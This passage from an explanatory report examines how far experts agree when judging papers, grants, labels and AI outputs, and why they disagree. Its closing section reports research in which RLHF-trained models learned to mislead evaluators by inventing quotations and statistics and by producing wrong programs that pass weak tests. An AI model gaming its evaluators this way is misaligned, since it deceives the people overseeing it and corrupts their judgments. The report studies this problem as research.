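| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after the first reviews | – | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |
| Share of papers with a split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
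| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. If they had accepted that share at random, they would have split on 35.1% of the papers, so kappa is 1 − 0.230/0.351, or about 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.33 for 2014.

The 2021 rate counts the 118 withdrawn papers as agreement, although neither committee made a final decision on them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out, which raises the split rate to 26.6% and lowers kappa slightly, to 0.31.

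The last two rows of the table describe the same result in different ways. If d is the share of papers with a split and a is the average acceptance rate, the share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject is:

d / (2a)

For 2021 this gives 0.230 / 0.454, or 51%. Committees choosing at random would have rejected 77% of each other's choices. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes had predicted a split rate of 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in an online forecast was about 30%. The split rate was not very surprising, but many researchers were shocked that a second committee would have rejected half of the accepted papers.

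Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become more arbitrary, although submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014. But the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted somewhere between 38% and 64% of the papers accepted that year.

Some authors in 2021 also put more work into answering the committee that seemed more favourable, which could have created splits. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher score. The conference accepted only two of those papers, and one favourable committee was normally enough for acceptance, so the 50 papers can account for very few of the 203 splits. Unequal effort by authors who answered both committees is harder to measure.

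### Less agreement about the best papers

Most accepted papers at NeurIPS become posters. A few also get a spotlight or, more rarely, a full oral presentation. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these distinctions and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one shared paper.

Area chairs had also marked decisions that could easily have gone the other way. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to estimate what would happen if the conference were more or less selective.

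| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 0.08 |
| All accepted papers except doubtful posters | 16.0% | 63% | 0.25 |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 0.34 |
| Actual decisions plus near misses | 34.4% | 43% | 0.35 |

Reviewers can agree less about which papers are best even if they judge those papers as well as the rest, because it is harder to agree on a rare choice. The two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at 0.586. If their overall judgments had the same correlation and followed a bell curve, two committees that each picked the top 3% would share about 7 of the 882 papers. The actual committees shared only 3, but luck could explain the difference. The chairs also considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which is probably more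 subjective than its quality.

When one committee recommended a paper for a spotlight, the other rejected it in 26 of 48 cases (54%), about the same share as for posters (51%). All six papers that one committee chose for an oral presentation were accepted by the other, but six is too few to show that oral recommendations were more reliable.

On 24 papers, or 12% of all the splits, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. Anyone who saw only one of the committees would have seen no disagreement.

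Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only 3 in common. They agreed on 95.6% of the papers, but only because they flagged so few. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers needed a flag, so clearer instructions might have helped.

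### Why the committees split

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed the chairs of papers on which the two committees had disagreed what the other committee had written, and asked them to explain the difference. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. The chairs who answered may have been more diligent than the rest, and both chairs responded for only 18 papers.

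Treating the easily reversible decisions as agreement would cut the split rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Many splits therefore came from forcing a yes/no decision on papers of middling appeal. But some chairs described real disagreements about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. In other cases, one committee found an important problem that the other missed, such as a wrong proof or very similar earlier work.

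Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement in about 6,000 review scores from 2014. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once general leniency is removed, about half of the remaining variance comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

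The estimate that half of the variance in review scores is subjective may be too low. The model implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, which Cortes and Lawrence treat as consistent with the 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two individual reviewers. By the formula for averaging raters, the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each should correlate at about 0.75. Applied in reverse to the observed 0.55, the formula implies that individual reviewers share only about 29% of the variance. Huang does the same calculation for 2021 and gets 26% if committees had four reviewers, or 32% if they had three. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, which makes part of their agreement look like a property of the paper.

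Reviewers are often short of time, and some work outside their speciality, but a lack of careful reading is unlikely to be the whole explanation for disagreement about merit, because co-authors, who can hardly have misread their own papers, also disagree about them. The 2021 organisers also asked authors to rank their own submissions. When two co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. Two people guessing would disagree half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33, almost the same as for the committees. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since ranking two papers is a different task from accepting one. Some of the disagreement may also come from co-authors favouring the paper they worked on most.

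### Journals and research funders

The NeurIPS results are typical of peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) for individual reviewers was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17. With an ICC of 0.34, the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.61, close to the 0.55 and 0.586 at NeurIPS. True agreement at journals may be lower, because the larger studies reported less agreement than the smaller ones.

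Grant reviews give similar results. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports an ICC of 0.26 for 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and others ranging from 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation. By its calculation, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach good reliability (0.75).

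Their own study covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average ICCs of 0.50 to 0.65. These may be higher because each application had nearly five reviews, not because Norwegian reviewers agree more. An average of five scores has a reliability of 0.64 even when a single reviewer's score has a reliability of only 0.26.

Hesselberg and colleagues also found that only 3.1% of the disagreement came from reviewers who consistently departed from their colleagues. Most of it depended on the particular application or remained unexplained, so removing unusual reviewers would help very little. Among the psychiatrists who rated chatbots, by contrast, one was far stricter than the others about disclaimers. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists agreed slightly less.

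Reviewers don't always agree more in more exact subjects. In the Austrian data, reliability was higher in the humanities than in the biosciences. An ICC also depends on how much the proposals differ in quality, so this doesn't show that humanities reviewers are better judges.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) argues that low agreement between reviewers limits how well any other method, such as an AI system, can match their scores. But a system can still match the experts better than they match each other, as with the radiologists' majority labels. If the ICC is 0.26, a system that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all qualified reviewers would correlate with one reviewer's scores at √0.26, or 0.51.

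### Did the papers with higher scores do better?

Consistent committees can still be wrong, for example if, as Cortes and Lawrence suggest, both accept the papers with the most references. AI reviewers may have a similar problem. *APRES* (2026) ran a version of the NeurIPS experiment with AI committees and found them more consistent than human ones. But *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

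A paper's merit can't be measured directly, so Cortes and Lawrence used citations as a rough substitute. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they compared each paper's review score with its citation count, using a logarithmic scale for citations so that a few famous papers would not dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

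Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones, though a correlation of 0.22 is weak evidence that they were good at either. The accepted papers also had similar scores, because the conference had already rejected most of the low-scoring ones, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. The result suggests that small differences between the scores of accepted papers are almost useless for predicting their later influence, but it doesn't show that scores were useless for choosing between all the submissions.

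Citations also measure something different from what the reviewers were scoring. A careful paper on a neglected topic may deserve a high score but attract few readers. Reviewers in 2014 separately rated potential impact, and for accepted papers this rating correlated somewhat better with citations (0.16). The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations.

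### Evidence since 2021

According to Huang, the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would change the decision. The conference has since grown, receiving 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2021.

Huang therefore estimated the split rate indirectly for ICLR, another large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. The method uses the spread of scores within and between papers to separate differences in paper quality from differences between reviewers, then simulates two committees for each paper. The estimated split rate was 20% to 25% between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend, while submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. These estimates may be slightly low. In a comparison with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the method gave 21.9% for committees of four, but the real rate was 26.6%. Allowing for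 some randomness in the area chairs' decisions raised the estimate to 25.7%.

A more recent trial at the ICML conference randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a rule that allowed limited help from them (Dudík 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Scores and decisions barely differed between the two groups. However, 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, which weakens the comparison. The trial also didn't measure whether a second committee would make the same decisions, and AI tools could change which papers get in without changing the average score.

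### Agreement about errors and about merit

A decision to accept a paper combines several judgments, such as whether the proofs are right, whether the idea is new and whether it matters. Reviewers can agree on all the facts and still weigh these judgments differently. Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, combined by a rule that the conference sets in advance.

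*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows how agreement differs between such judgments. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. They first judged whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones on a three-level scale. For those that were at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A second scientist independently judged some of the criticisms. The figures below for chance agreement follow from the agreement rates and kappas.

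| Question | Criticisms judged twice | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 |

The scientists disagreed about correctness for about one criticism in seven, and about significance for two in five. This fits the idea that experts agree more about specific errors than about importance. But the kappas for the two questions are nearly the same, because most of the criticisms were correct and the significance question offered three answers instead of two. A fairer test would need many more incorrect criticisms.

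Scientists also rarely raised the same criticisms. Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's points were also made by another human reviewer of the same paper. For 43.8%, the other reviewer had at least commented on the same part of the paper. Two reviewers may therefore reach different verdicts because they noticed different things, even if each would accept the other's points as correct. AI reviewers overlapped much more. When each point in one review was paired with each point in another, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same criticism, compared with about 3% from two humans.

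The NeurIPS experiment gives another reason to separate errors from merit. In 2021, when the two committees disagreed about a paper, the conference could reject it if the less favourable committee had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. It rejected only four papers this way. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions the committees set together. Both committees may have missed other errors, and many smaller flaws will have influenced the decisions. But in nearly all the splits, neither committee had found an error serious enough to decide the outcome, so they disagreed mainly about whether the paper was good enough.

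The experiments are therefore strong evidence that small committees judge overall merit unreliably, particularly when picking the very best papers. They are much weaker evidence about whether experts can check a particular claim. Two committees could disagree about whether to accept a paper and still agree that its main proof is wrong once someone points out the faulty line.

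## Whether discussion and stated reasons resolve disagreement

Few of the NeurIPS chairs who commented on a split decision came to agree with the other committee. By contrast, a doctor who has overlooked a spot of blood on an eye scan may change the diagnosis as soon as a colleague points to it. The initial agreement rate could be the same in both cases, so to find out why experts disagree, researchers also have to ask them again or let them talk, for example. The table shows what different results would suggest.

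| Procedure | Suggests an error | Suggests an underspecified question | Suggests different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same expert again | The expert withdraws the first answer | The expert switches between answers or accepts both | The expert gives the same answer for the same reason |
| Record reasons | A reason contains a false fact or omits a relevant one | Experts interpret the question differently | Experts agree on the facts and the question but weigh them differently |
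| Give more time or information | One expert finds a mistake | Experts agree once they know the context | Experts still disagree |
| Let experts confer | One expert accepts having missed something | Experts agree on a rule and can both apply it | Each expert can explain the other's view but still rejects it |
| Wait for the outcome | The outcome contradicts one answer | The outcome fits both answers, read differently | Experts agree on what happened but not on whether it was acceptable |

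None of these signs is conclusive. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who twice labels as false the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. Their labels are consistent only because they lack medical knowledge.

### Asking the same people again

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences by having people judge their own earlier answers. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, each annotator saw all 1,933 answers with the reasons but without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers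 treated a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their reason.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral", one chose "contradiction" and one thought the second sentence followed from the first. In the second round, all four agreed that it did not follow, including the one who had thought it did. All four also accepted "neutral", because the text gives only the lowest price. The annotator who had chosen "contradiction" withdrew it, but two others now found it reasonable. The annotators therefore agreed on "neutral" but still disagreed about whether "contradiction" was also acceptable.

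Across the whole set, the annotators stood by 89% of their own answers. Removing the other 11% raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Mistakes therefore explain some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. Alpha rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only answers that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. That increase is weaker evidence about mistakes, because discarding answers that colleagues reject would probably raise agreement even if those answers were right. Annotators stood by 92 "neutral" answers that their colleagues rejected, and this method can't show who was right about those.

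The annotators were about three computational linguistics students and one of the researchers, not senior experts. The sentence pairs came from a set that earlier annotators had disagreed about. The new annotators also reread their own answers together with everyone else's reasons, so a colleague may have persuaded some of them to change their minds. A better test would show people the sentences again before they see any reasons.

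Chew and colleagues reanalysed the second round to see what predicted whether one person would accept another's answer. Of the variance they attributed to a particular source, about 49% came from how strict the judge was, 40% from the sentence pair, 10% from particular combinations of judge and answer's author, and 1% from the author alone. They conclude that the annotators had stable individual views of what was correct.

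This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. According to the formula in their paper, if truths were individual, the author and the author–judge combination should matter much more than the sentence pair, but the sentence pair mattered more than both together. A strict judge may also share a lenient judge's idea of the right answer but demand a better reason. With only four people, the percentages are rough. Chew and colleagues call this kind of result evidence, not proof, since two people may regularly agree only because they share a misleading shortcut or the same training.

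### When one rater would accept several answers

The annotators who accepted both "neutral" and "contradiction" for the preprints showed *rating indeterminacy*, in which a single rater considers more than one label reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, 2025) traces it to missing context and to vague definitions of words such as "toxic". Most rating tasks hide it by making people choose one label.

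Forcing raters to choose one label can create disagreement between people who have identical views. Suppose every rater thinks a comment could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic, and each picks a label at random. Two raters will agree only half the time, and over many such comments kappa will be about 0. If they could tick every label they considered reasonable, they would all tick both and agree perfectly.

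The forced choices don't show how often this happens. For example, suppose 60% of raters label a comment "toxic" and 40% label it "not toxic". If each rater accepts only the label they chose, 40% would object if a website removed the comment as toxic. But if 20% accept only "toxic" and 80% accept both labels, and half of that 80% happen to choose "toxic", nobody would object. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations of underlying views can fit the same forced choices, unless the task tells raters what to do when several labels seem right.

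This also affects the choice of an AI judge. In the final version of the study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine language models, choosing the judge that best matched people's forced choices led to results up to 31% worse than choosing by comparing the sets of labels that people and models would accept. One reason is that models differ in how they choose when more than one label is acceptable. When models rated the fluency of summaries and chose the unfavourable answer, they would also have accepted the favourable one between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

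However, the people in these datasets had given only forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate, under a range of assumptions, which other labels those people would have accepted. The study therefore shows how much damage indeterminacy could do, but not how common it is among human experts.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it, or letting raters select every reasonable label. If a large set of forced-choice ratings already exists, collecting both forced-choice and select-all answers for a small part of it (they used 100 items) can help to correct the rest. Select-all answers may still miss some indeterminacy. The annotators in VariErr could give several labels, but the totals imply that they did so at most about 13% of the time. One of the annotators who later accepted "contradiction" for the preprints had at first chosen only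 "neutral". People may not realise that they would accept another answer until they read a good reason for it.

### Recorded reasons and clearer rules in NewsBench

Experts checking factual claims in *NewsBench* reached an alpha of only 0.39, and their recorded reasons showed that most of the disagreement came from how strictly they applied the standard. For example, two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit.

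The alpha of 0.39 also looks worse than the experts' raw agreement. The researchers chose the test claims so that about a fifth were unsupported. If the experts marked a fifth of the claims false, that alpha would mean they agreed about 80% of the time.

Some experts may have overlooked facts as well. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim had an identifiable problem. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. But the 60% is not an error rate for the experts, because they had instructions to mark ambiguous claims true, and an expert may have noticed a problem and correctly followed that rule.

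Clearer guidelines improved agreement on a different task, in which experts classified the sources that AI systems cited, for example as scholarly or journalistic. Alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the researchers refined the guidelines. It was 0.83 on new material labelled by experts who had not helped write them, so the improvement did not depend on the original group having learned to think alike.

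The experts agreed much more about whether an answer was politically neutral (alpha 0.72) than about whether a claim was true, even though neutrality sounds more subjective. They judged neutrality with a flowchart that senior journalists, officials and others had helped to develop. It specifies, for example, what an answer should do when a question contains a loaded premise. NewsBench accepts that reasonable people could choose different rules. The higher alpha shows that experts can apply the flowchart consistently, but it doesn't show that the flowchart defines neutrality correctly.

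### Letting experts confer

Discussion clearly helped in one study of eye scans. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, Krause and colleagues at Google (2018) studied images used to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. Retinal specialists graded the images and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The researchers compared this consensus with the majority vote of ophthalmologists who had worked separately.

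The majority vote and the consensus gave different grades for 193 images. The most common reason, in 36% of cases, was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Image artefacts accounted for 20% and misclassified bleeding for 16%. A specialist can point to any of these on the screen, and a colleague who looks again can usually see it. The majority vote caught only 84% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease.

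The study can't show how much of the difference came from discussion, because the specialists also knew more about retinas than the ophthalmologists did. The specialists' consensus was the standard, so any mistake they all made would have counted as correct. Still, most of the listed causes are oversights, which more votes wouldn't correct if the voters were likely to miss the same tiny bulge.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), studied discussion among crowd workers (people paid to label data online) on one objective and one subjective task. They found that discussion could make answers more accurate but didn't resolve every case. Whether a case was resolved depended on how much and why the workers disagreed at first, and on how much and how well they discussed it. The University of Waterloo, where the researchers worked, lists fuzzy definitions,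 missing context and imprecise questions among the causes of such disagreements.

When discussion fails to resolve a disagreement, the quality of the discussion may be the reason. Two people who still disagree after exchanging one sentence each may not have reached the point that divides them. *Cicero* (2018) tested longer discussions with crowd workers on two difficult text tasks, one of which was to identify how the people or places in a sentence were related. Workers who could reply to each other over several turns were much more accurate than those using earlier methods of argument, in which each side made its case only once. The workers were also trained in how to argue, so the extra turns may not explain all of the improvement.

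Discussion can also produce a rule for later cases. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people who disagreed about an item explained their criteria to each other and then wrote a guideline for similar items. The researchers first measured whether uncertainty about an item came mainly from ambiguity or from disagreement, then used added context for ambiguity and discussion for disagreement. Among the most uncertain tenth of cases, discussion reduced disagreement by 22% when people rated how similar two words were, but by only 11% when they rated how toxic a comment was. Added context reduced ambiguity by 21% for word similarity and 26% for toxicity. Discussion may have helped less with toxicity because those ratings depend more on values, but two tasks are too few to establish this.

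### The argument over adjudication

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the study of three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, argues that adjudication could not have resolved their disagreements. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and the researchers worried that more discussion would measure "group conformity" instead of independent judgment. They also think the ratings came from different clinical philosophies, so agreeing on a score would require someone to abandon theirs. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5 for respecting their limits, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those replies a 2. Finally, adjudication assumes there is a correct answer, but psychiatrist B said there is "no blood test for a good response".

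These are good reasons for doubt, but the researchers didn't test them. The practice session came before the ratings, so the psychiatrists could not discuss the disputes that arose later. The study also doesn't report how A responded to C's case for explicit disclaimers, which A might have found persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that better calibration could reduce some of the differences.

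In the dispute about disclaimers, A and C would almost certainly agree on whether a particular reply reminds the user that it comes from an AI. They disagree about whether it should, partly, perhaps, because they predict different effects on what users do. Researchers could test those predictions by showing the reminder to a random subset of users and comparing how many in each group seek professional help. If the reminder made no difference and C still insisted on it, for example because users have a right to know, the remaining disagreement would be about values.

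Such a trial would be slow. Psychiatrist A noted that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Still, later evidence might bear on the question even without a blood test.

The opposing argument is that many disagreements end as soon as someone points out an overlooked fact. A doctor who accepts having missed a microaneurysm corrects an error without changing their approach to medicine. Similarly, some reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam accepted a disputed answer after a colleague showed them a decades-old paper that confirmed it. If evaluators treated every such disagreement as a legitimate difference of perspective, they would preserve errors that a short discussion could have removed.

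Both sides are probably right about their own examples, so it would be a mistake to use one procedure for every disagreement. The psychiatrist study recommends asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin and keeping the ratings for each approach separate. That would work well for the dispute over disclaimers. But if a psychiatrist simply missed a hint of suicide in a message, this procedure would treat the mistake as part of their clinical approach. It seems better to let experts check each other's facts first, and to keep the ratings separate only if they still disagree.

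Adjudicators also need to be able to leave a case open, as the auditors of Humanity's Last Exam did when their experts still disagreed after a review. If a procedure must always produce one answer, it will do so even for questions of value. NewsBench, for example, sends disagreements to a senior expert for a final ruling. This is a practical way to complete an answer key, but it doesn't show whether another senior expert would have ruled the same way.

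### When agreement comes from pressure

A group can also agree because its most senior member spoke first or because everyone wants to finish. An outsider can't distinguish this from agreement based on evidence. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* describes a common way of scoring exams and other performances that creates similar pressure without any discussion. Two judges rate each piece of work, and if their scores differ by more than one point, a third judge's score replaces the one further from it. Judges who often differ widely from their partners have to retrain and may lose the job. Judges therefore have a reason to guess their partner's score, and the final data can't contain a gap of more than one point. An agreement rate calculated from such data is almost no evidence that the judges see the same quality in the work.

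Discussion can make a group's verdict worse while making its average estimate more accurate. Suppose five reviewers estimate how many of 1,000 users a chatbot's reply would mislead, and the developer will reject the reply if the number is above 100. The true number is 90. Their private estimates are 50, 60, 80, 200 and 400, an average of 158, and three of the five correctly vote to accept the reply. After hearing one another's estimates, they revise their own to 110, 110, 120, 130 and 130. The average is now 120, much closer to 90, but all five wrongly vote to reject the reply.

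Researchers can reduce the pressure by collecting private answers before and after the discussion, and by hiding who gave which reason, as VariErr did. They can also ask people again a few weeks later. Someone who only gave in to a colleague may return to their first answer, while someone who has seen the microaneurysm probably won't.

A second group that discusses the same cases independently provides a further check on whether the first group agreed because of the evidence. If it did, the second group will often find that evidence too. But if the first group followed a forceful colleague, the second has no particular reason to reach the same verdict, unless its members already held the same belief.

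## When experts agree and are wrong

Asking experts again, recording their reasons and letting them confer all follow up a disagreement. If every expert makes the same mistake about an AI output, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look, and the mistake becomes the agreed verdict. This is the most serious objection to using disagreement as a warning sign. Agreement can even rise as such errors spread, as the shared-error formula showed.

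Experts can share an error because they have the same training or beliefs, or because they saw the same AI suggestion before deciding. They can also all be misled by a system whose training rewarded outputs that looked right.

### Shared training and beliefs

Experts can spread an error simply by trusting a colleague. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist, had taught a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann dozens of times. Software from Axiom Math, a company that checks proofs by computer, then flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. When Kominers called other economists, they said that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it. A gap in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, but if each economist was relying on Aumann, decades of acceptance added little evidence about that step.

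*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement with trained people is a good measure of quality. Three human coders and five language models labelled 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI assistant. For each message, they could choose any number of labels from a list of 72 that included "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A separate education expert then compared 855 pairs of label sets, each pair for the same message, and chose the better set in each pair without knowing who had produced them.

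The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and the other chooses only "Grading", the index is 0.5. The human coders averaged about 0.52 with one another and 0.30 with the models. By the usual standard, all five models did worse than the human coders.

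The blinded expert saw no such gap. When comparing a person's labels with a model's, the expert had a clear preference in 515 cases and chose the person's labels in 51.5% of them. The researchers also used all the clear preferences to rank the eight coders.

| Model | Agreement with human coders | Preferred over a human coder | Place in the blind ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.340 | 57.8% | 3 |
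| GPT-5.5 | 0.330 | 49.1% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.322 | 58.8% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.276 | 37.3% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.234 | 39.8% | 8 |

The people took second, fifth and sixth place. Claude Opus came first by a negligible margin, since the ranking implies that the expert would prefer it to the best human coder only about 52% of the time. Agreement with people identified the two weakest models but failed as a way to compare the models with the people.

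Liu and colleagues also argue that the human coders shared some errors. The coders agreed moderately well (0.48) about "ELA Skills Development", a label for English language arts. When only one of the two sets contained this label, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% if a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders read the label too narrowly. The coders could have acquired this habit while training together for three rounds and writing a joint protocol.

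But if the coders read the labels too narrowly, that explains only half of this result. Coders who apply a label too rarely should usually be right when they do apply it, yet the expert rejected most of the human uses as well. Only 284 messages had labels from more than one person, so for most of the messages where the expert overruled a coder, the study doesn't show whether other coders agreed with that coder. The percentages for individual labels also come from few comparisons, with a median of 18. For some labels, the expert strongly favoured the people. The expert endorsed 86% of the human uses of "Tiered Scaffolding", which means giving students different levels of support, and 27% of the models' uses.

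The result also depends on one expert's judgment. The models that did best gave slightly more labels per message than the human coders did, so an expert who liked fuller labelling would have favoured them. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Their study is good evidence that an expert can prefer labels other than the ones coders agree on, but weaker evidence that the labels the coders agreed on were wrong.

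### Seeing the same AI suggestion

People who work separately are no longer independent if they all see the same suggested answer first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 quotes using 20 themes. The quotes came from New York community conversations about health and vaccines. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw a list of labels from GPT-4.

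When annotators could see GPT-4's suggested labels, the share of those labels that a majority chose rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each group's majority labels using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary labels and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions, although the model itself had not changed. Llama 3.1, also unchanged, went from 0.44 to 0.79.

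Ordinary quality checks would have missed the problem. Annotators with suggestions were no faster, failed comprehension questions about as often, and felt more confident. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect. The suggestions also changed how the community appeared to make vaccine decisions, as the number of quotes labeled as showing decisions based on data rose from 4 to 19.

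Some of the change may have been an improvement, because suggestions can help annotators notice themes they had overlooked, but the study had no independent answer key to check this against. The higher scores are not evidence that the models were good at the task, because the annotators had partly copied the reference answers from the models.

Experts also seem susceptible to a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators chose the same labels as a model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they could see its suggestions.

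When experts copy a model's answers, they can agree more often while becoming less accurate. Suppose two experts answer yes/no questions with 85% accuracy, a model is 80% accurate, and all their errors are independent. The experts agree on about 75% of the questions. If each expert instead copies the model's answer on a random 60% of the questions, their agreement rises to 82% and their accuracy falls to 82%. The model's apparent accuracy, measured against one of these experts, rises from 71% to 88%.

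One precaution is to record each expert's answer before showing them the model's. This also matters in audits that use models to find mistakes in an answer key, because an expert who reads the model's proposed correction first may be too easily convinced by it.

### Outputs shaped to win approval

Raters can also make the same mistake because the output is misleading. Many developers train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people approve of some wrong answers, training can make such answers more common.

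Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now far out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

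| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from ratings on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

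The models' actual accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

Such training could make disagreement less useful as a warning. Suppose two evaluators independently approve 46.7% of wrong outputs each. They will disagree on about half of the wrong outputs and both approve 22%. If each approves 70.2%, they will disagree on only 42% and both approve 49%.

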